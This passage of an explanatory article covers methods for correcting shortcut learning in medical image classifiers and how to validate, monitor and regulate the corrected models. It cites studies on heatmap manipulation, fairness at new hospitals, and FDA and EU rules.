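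DFR was at a disadvantage because its creators recommend retraining the last layer on images from outside the network's training set. Delzer and Bender used images from the original training set so that every method would start from the same data. In most cases the network already classified all 32 balanced images correctly, so DFR had almost no errors to learn from. The exception was the follicles, where DFR had 93 images per group and the network initially classified 81.6% of them correctly. DFR came second there with 82.7%. Group DRO was at a similar disadvantage, since developers normally use it from the start of training.

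Delzer and Bender left A-ClArC out of their 2026 study because it is so similar to P-ClArC. The two are hard to tell apart on Camelyon17, where either hospital's stain colour can count as the artifact. The researchers tried both choices and kept the one that did better on validation. Swapping the hospitals exchanges the two methods' reference points. Because the head was also fine-tuned behind the projection, one of the choices amounts to A-ClArC with its extra step left in place. The result reported for P-ClArC on Camelyon17 may therefore come from either method.

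These differences make the studies hard to combine. Dreyer and colleagues showed that, on planted artifacts and with enough validation data to choose $\lambda$, RR-ClArC beats A-ClArC and usually beats a projection without retraining. When data were scarce and the projection was retrained, its lead was smaller and sometimes disappeared. None of the three studies compared RR-ClArC with A-ClArC on a natural artifact in medical images, such as rulers beside moles, though a developer of a skin classifier would find that comparison most useful. The follicle test comes closest, but its test set is too small to show which method works better.

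### When to use each approach

RR-ClArC is the better choice when a developer has reliable artifact labels and enough validation images from the rare groups to tune the penalty strength. With 64 images in a group, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 5 points, so choosing between dozens of settings requires more images. The original network must not have trained on these images, because it may have memorised them. Cross-validation, in which every image serves for validation in turn, would therefore require retraining the biased network each time. Collecting more images from the rare groups is usually a better use of effort.

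The penalty is also better when a feature leads to errors on one diagnosis but is good evidence for another, because a developer can apply the penalty to a single output, whereas projection removes the feature for all outputs.

P-ClArC followed by retraining is the safer option when labels are few or doubtful. It raised average-group accuracy in every test Delzer and Bender ran, including those with SpRAy labels, and it is quick enough to try at many layers. However, it can still lower accuracy for the patients it is meant to help. On the asymmetric Camelyon17 data with SpRAy labels, worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 32.2% while average-group accuracy rose slightly.

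A-ClArC suits a developer who can retrain the head but has no good way to choose $\lambda$. In the original comparison, it improved accuracy on biased images in all six medical tests and never collapsed. Nobody has shown whether it is better or worse than a retrained P-ClArC, but the two differ only in their reference point, so trying both takes little extra work.

If retraining is impossible, reactive P-ClArC is preferable to plain P-ClArC, provided the developer has checked how reliably its condition identifies images with the artifact. If every group has around 90 or more labelled images, it makes sense to run DFR first, because it takes a few epochs and gives a baseline that any more elaborate correction has to beat.

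## What a corrected model must show before clinical use

The usual evidence that a correction worked is higher accuracy on biased test images. But a correction can raise accuracy on these images by reversing the shortcut instead of removing it. Suppose it overshoots and changes the toy classifier's score from $a_1 - 2a_2$ to $a_1 + 2a_2$, so that a patch now counts towards melanoma. On a biased test set of melanomas with patches, the original classifier detected only those with $a_1$ above 2, while the new one detects all those with $a_1$ above −2. Results on clean images stay the same because $a_2$ is 0. The new classifier passes both tests, but it calls a plainly harmless mole with $a_1 = -1$ malignant when a patch lies beside it.

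### Accuracy in every group

Harmless moles with a patch would have exposed the problem, so the first check is to measure accuracy before and after the correction in each group, defined by the diagnosis and which artifacts are present. Each additional artifact doubles the number of groups. Two diagnoses and three artifacts give 16 groups, some of which may contain only a handful of patients.

Small patient groups make differences in a classifier's accuracy look larger than they are. Even if the classifier is equally good for everyone, the measured gap between the best and worst group is almost always above zero, because each group's accuracy is an estimate. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, measured how large a gap chance alone produces. They trained 133 simple classifiers on the outputs of 13 public pretrained networks and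 repeatedly resampled the test patients, keeping each patient's images together because images of the same patient are not independent. For chest X-rays from one Boston hospital, the median gap in AUC between the best and worst race groups was 0.060, but sampling alone would have produced a gap of 0.046.

Group accuracy also cannot reveal reliance on an artifact that nobody has labelled.

### Sensitivity at the clinical threshold

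Correcting a classifier can shift its scores relative to the threshold a clinic uses. If fine-tuning adds 1 to every score, the ranking and therefore the AUC stay the same, but the clinic gets many more alarms. The developer should therefore choose the threshold again on validation images, then keep it fixed while measuring sensitivity and specificity on the test images.

Comparing AUCs between groups can miss differences in false positive rate, as Lotfinia and colleagues found when they tested 117 chest X-ray classifiers at two hospitals. They set each classifier's threshold to detect 80% of the positive validation images. No classifier's AUC differed significantly between race groups at either hospital, but the false positive rate differed significantly for 107 classifiers at one hospital and 54 at the other, with median gaps of 12 and 6 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding.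 The groups were too small to rule out moderate differences in AUC. At the first hospital, a gap in AUC typically had to reach about 0.08 to be statistically significant, even before the correction for multiple tests.

Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining the threshold for each group before retraining a model. For the toy classifier, a threshold of −2 for lesions with a patch and 0 for the others would cancel the shortcut exactly, if something could detect the patch reliably. Lotfinia and colleagues did not test separate thresholds, which would not help if an artifact changed the ranking of patients within a group.

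Estimating sensitivity precisely requires many patients with the disease. If the corrected classifier detects 18 of 20 melanomas with ink, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. With 180 out of 200, the interval narrows to about 85% to 94%, but developers rarely have 200 images from the group that matters most.

### Inserting and removing the artifact

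A test that changes only the artifact partly avoids this shortage because it can use patients from the common groups. The developer adds a patch to a lesion, or removes one, and compares the model's outputs for the two images. DeGrave and colleagues ran such a test when they swapped the letters on two X-rays. For artifacts that are hard to paste, *RoentMod* (2025) presents a tool that edits real chest X-rays by combining an X-ray generator with a general image-editing model, without further training either one.

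Covering part of an image is a cruder test. *Mask of truth* (2024) describes networks that could still classify medical images from irrelevant regions, most strikingly in chest X-rays. But hiding the lungs may make a network rely more on a pacemaker than it otherwise would, and the paper presents masking as a way to assess the risk of shortcut learning, not to determine whether it is present.

The edit must leave the disease alone. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, derives a bound that takes bad edits into account. Leaving out the allowances for sampling error, it is

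$$\text{error on edited images} \;\le\; \text{error on ordinary images} + \frac{\Gamma}{1-\delta},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the share of accepted edits that change the classifier's output and $\delta$ is the largest plausible share of accepted edits that altered the disease. An expert estimates $\delta$ by checking a random sample of them.

Suppose a classifier is wrong on 10% of 2,000 ordinary images, 3% of 2,000 edits change its output, and an expert finds no bad edit among 200. After allowing for sampling error, the classifier's error on edited images is below about 20%, with 95% confidence. This bound is loose, and it assumes that the acceptance check does not favour particular kinds of patient.

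Even when the average rate of changed outputs is low, the changes can be concentrated in the dangerous cases. If 5% of the images show melanoma, changed outputs on 3% of all images could mean changed outputs on 60% of the melanomas, so developers should count the changes separately for each diagnosis. A network may also respond differently to an inserted artifact than to a real one, as happened with the pasted light reflections.

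### Images from other hospitals

Testing at hospitals that supplied no training data can reveal problems nobody thought to insert. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, reports that models lost up to 24% of their specificity on outside data, while sensitivity stayed above 85% in most external tests. Reporting only sensitivity would have hidden the loss of specificity.

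Accuracy can fall at a new hospital because the patients, scanners or definitions of the disease differ, even if the classifier isn't using a shortcut. It can also stay high when the correction has failed. If the new hospital never places patches beside lesions, the corrected and uncorrected toy classifiers will have almost the same accuracy there. A shortcut will also keep giving right answers wherever the artifact still correlates with the diagnosis, as with chest tubes. The developer therefore needs to know how often the artifact appears at the new site and with which diagnosis.

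### Monitoring after release

Monitoring covers changes after deployment, such as a new scanner or a software update. Missed cases can take years to come to light, so hospitals often have to track the model's outputs rather than its accuracy.

In the invented clinic with 1,000 patients, a classifier without the shortcut raises 140 alarms. If the shortcut returned and made the classifier miss 12 more melanomas, the count would fall to 128. Nobody would notice this drop, because the count varies by about 11 by chance from one group of 1,000 patients to the next. The clinic could record which lesions have ink beside them. If these were the 20 marked melanomas and 100 harmless moles, the shortcut's return would lower the expected number of alarms among them from 28 to 16. That drop of 12 is more than twice the chance variation of about 5. Recording an artifact makes the drop far easier to see,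 but the clinic can only record artifacts it already knows about.

### Heatmaps that look right

A correction can make a heatmap look right while the network still uses the artifact, so the heatmap that many developers would add to these checks can be misleading. Suppose the toy classifier's heatmap shows the size of the gradient at each pixel, with 1 on a pixel of the lesion and 2 on the patch. The patch then has two thirds of the total. Suppose also that two other neighbouring pixels in the lesion, $p$ and $q$, have the same value as each other in every real image, and that the correction adds $50(p - q)$ to the score. This term is zero on every real image, so the outputs on those images don't change. But the gradients at $p$ and $q$ are now 50 and −50, which reduces the patch's share of the heatmap to about 2% even though the patch still lowers the score by 2.

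*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) showed that any classifier can be replaced by another that behaves the same on real data but produces almost any chosen heatmap. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) produced misleading heatmaps by fine-tuning networks with an extra penalty on the heatmap, with little loss of accuracy.

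These deliberate manipulations don't show that ordinary corrections have the same effect by accident. But RRR also fine-tunes a network with a penalty on an explanation, so a cleaner gradient heatmap afterwards is weak evidence that the correction worked. As with RR-ClArC and the TCAV score, a fairer test is a measure that the training did not optimise, such as the change in output when the developer inserts the artifact.

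People also cannot recognise some cues in a heatmap. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* cites work in which networks predicted patients' race from several kinds of medical image, although human experts could see no sign of it.

### Removing one shortcut and strengthening another

A correction can also reduce the harm from the shortcut it targets while increasing the harm from another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) tested this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* with composite photographs of cars. The networks had to tell city cars from country cars. The background matched the type of car in 95% of the training images, as did a second object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. They then corrected the networks using labels for the background, the object or both.

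The table shows how many percentage points accuracy dropped, compared with images in the training proportions, when one or both cues were misleading.

| Method | Labels used | Background misleading | Object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | None | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
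| DFR | Background | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| DFR | Object | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |
| DFR | Both | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |

Every correction that used labels for one cue increased the drop in accuracy when the other cue was misleading. Worst-group accuracy would not have shown this. Group DRO with object labels raised accuracy from 28% to 41% in the worst group, where both cues were misleading, but lowered it from 82% to 64% where only the background was misleading. The training data had 19 times as many images in the second group as in the first.

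Alavi's analysis suggests why both can happen at once. Give the toy classifier a second shortcut, ink, which raises the score by 1.5:

$$\text{score} = a_1 - 2\,a_2 + 1.5\,a_3 .$$

A melanoma with $a_1 = 1$ and both a patch and ink in the image scores 0.5, and the classifier detects it. If a correction removes only the ink's influence, the score falls to −1 and the classifier misses the melanoma, because the ink had been offsetting the patch's weight, which the correction left unchanged.

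For a simplified linear model, Alavi proves that removing more shortcuts never lowers accuracy on the worst combination of shortcuts, but can make the model misclassify other groups it previously got right. Not every shortcut has to be removed, as long as the signs of disease outweigh the remaining shortcuts combined. In simulations of that model, the theory correctly predicted the direction of 99.4% of the changes in group accuracy. When artifacts were randomised in only half of the training images, 35% of the predicted losses occurred, so incomplete corrections may also cause fewer of these losses.

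Li and colleagues reduced reliance on both shortcuts by training a separate last layer for each kind of altered image and combining the layers' outputs. The drops shrank to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, but the method requires knowing the types of shortcut in advance.

None of these images were medical, but *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* offers a suitable design for chest X-rays and skin lesions. It inserts two artifacts at once, ties each to a different diagnosis in the training images, and balances them across the diagnoses in the test images. A developer correcting for ink could do the same with ink and rulers and report results for every combination.

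### Fairness corrections at a new hospital

When the unwanted feature is a patient's age, sex or race, developers often aim for equal error rates between groups. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether this equality holds on data from elsewhere. They trained 3,456 networks on X-rays from one Boston hospital, covering four diagnostic tasks, four patient attributes, six training methods, 12 settings and three repetitions. They then tested the networks on five other collections. They measured the gap between groups in how often the networks missed disease.

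At the original hospital, the rate at which uncorrected networks missed an enlarged heart differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Group DRO and an adversarial method could close this gap with a similar AUC. But smaller gaps often came with worse calibration, meaning that the predicted probabilities matched the actual frequency of disease less well for some groups.

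Overall accuracy carried over to the other collections fairly predictably, but fairness did not. The correlation between a network's fairness gap at the original hospital and its gap elsewhere was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs when comparing age groups, but −0.50 for collapsed lungs when comparing groups defined by both sex and race. Of 16 pairings of a condition with a type of patient group, five had a negative correlation and three more had only a weak positive one. In the negative cases, the networks that looked fairest in development tended to be among the less fair elsewhere.

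Using a model at a new hospital can also create a gap between groups if its performance worsens more for one than another. One network trained in California had almost no gap between the sexes, but in Boston the rate at which it classified sick patients as healthy rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men.

Yang and colleagues found that choosing the network whose activations were least predictive of the attribute gave smaller gaps between patient groups on outside data than choosing the network with the smallest gap on the original data. Developers can apply this rule without outside data. But the finding is an average over 42 tests, so the rule does not replace a test at the hospital that will use the model.

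Lotfinia and colleagues later found differences in false positive rates between groups for every pretrained network they tried, and even for one with random weights, which makes the gaps Yang and colleagues found harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues also measured error rates at a single threshold for all groups, so part of those gaps may have come from the threshold and not from a shortcut.

### Features that are both a shortcut and evidence

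A classifier can safely ignore a ruler in an image, but ignoring a patient's age or sex can cause errors because many diseases are more common in some groups. Suppose a disease affects 10% of a hospital's older patients and 2% of its younger ones, and an X-ray shows a sign that is 20 times as likely with the disease as without it. The correct probabilities are 69% for an older patient and 29% for a younger one. If the two groups are equally large, a classifier that ignores age gives both patients a probability of about 56%, which is too low for the older patient and too high for the younger one.

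Using age, which is sound at the first hospital, would be a shortcut at another hospital where the disease affected 5% of patients at every age. The correct probability there would be 51% for everyone, but the classifier that had learned to use age would still give the younger patient 29% and, with a threshold of 50%, would miss the case.

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, proposed a way to test whether a model uses an attribute such as age as a shortcut. They count an attribute's influence as a shortcut if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance. They train many versions of a network with a second output that predicts age. In some versions, they scale up the gradient from this output so that the shared layers represent age more strongly. In others, they reverse the gradient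 so that the layers represent age less. If fairness changes systematically with how well the activations predict age, the network is using age as a shortcut.

Across 125 versions of a classifier for fluid around the lungs, the error in predicting age correlated weakly with unfairness (−0.22). The correlation strengthened to −0.67 when the researchers changed the data so that patients with fluid were on average 11 years older than those without, and it was no longer significant when they matched the ages. Matching ages also made the networks fairer without lowering their AUC. In a separate test on enlarged hearts, race acted as a shortcut, and some versions were fairer than the original and just as accurate.

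Acne patients were 18.6 years younger on average than patients with other skin conditions, and the classifier was worse at finding acne in older people. But the correlation (−0.18) was not significant, so Brown and colleagues concluded that a shortcut was probably not the main cause of this difference. Their evidence is weak, because −0.18 is close to the −0.22 that counted as evidence of a shortcut for lung fluid. The test detects whether a shortcut is present but does not measure its size, and it can mislead if some groups are small.

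Brown and colleagues also warn against judging a network by how well its activations predict an attribute. Among networks whose activations predicted age equally well, those trained on matched data had almost no unfairness, while those trained on the skewed data had a 47% disparity in performance per decade of age. Yang and colleagues' selection rule is consistent with this finding because it compares networks trained on the same data.

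Removing such a feature is most justified when its link to the disease depends on local circumstances. Race, for example, may stand in for income or access to care, which differ between places and change over time. A classifier can also give age or sex too much weight compared with the image, which would harm atypical patients such as men with breast cancer. Keeping the feature is most justified when the link is biological and stable. Yang and colleagues argue that a model should then rely on the attribute as much as its true causal effect justifies, and that those who deploy the model should decide whether the attribute may stand in for social causes. The causal effect is usually difficult to estimate.

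Removing a shortcut can also make disease predictions worse. *Hybrid Vision Transformer-GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) compares two programs that edit X-rays to hide age and sex. The convolutional version ranked last of six approaches by AUC across 30 combinations of finding and attribute, and it visibly distorted the disease predictions in the examples shown. With the transformer version, AUC was not significantly lower than with the original images.

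### What regulators require

In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs a new FDA submission for a change that could significantly affect a cleared device's safety or effectiveness, and retraining a classifier to ignore an artifact could easily qualify. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a change needs no new submission if it follows a predetermined change control plan that the FDA has already authorised. In its guidance, the FDA asks for the plan to include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. A plan could cover retraining on images from new scanners, but it is less useful for a shortcut nobody has discovered yet, because the manufacturer has to describe the change in advance.

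The EU AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside body's assessment under EU device law. Most diagnostic image classifiers meet this definition. Their makers will have to manage risks, examine their data for biases that could affect health and safety, meet standards of accuracy and robustness, allow for human oversight and monitor the product after sale. Changes planned and assessed in advance do not require a new assessment, much as in the United States.

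These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices. Until then, makers must follow the existing device rules, which require clinical evaluation and surveillance after sale.

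Neither section 515C nor the AI Act mentions shortcuts or requires a test that inserts or removes an artifact. The EU duty to examine data for bias could cover a spurious correlation, and an FDA reviewer could ask about one. Yang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the FDA did not require external validation of clinical AI models. A manufacturer could therefore meet the general requirements with good average results and never report how its classifier performs on melanomas with ink.
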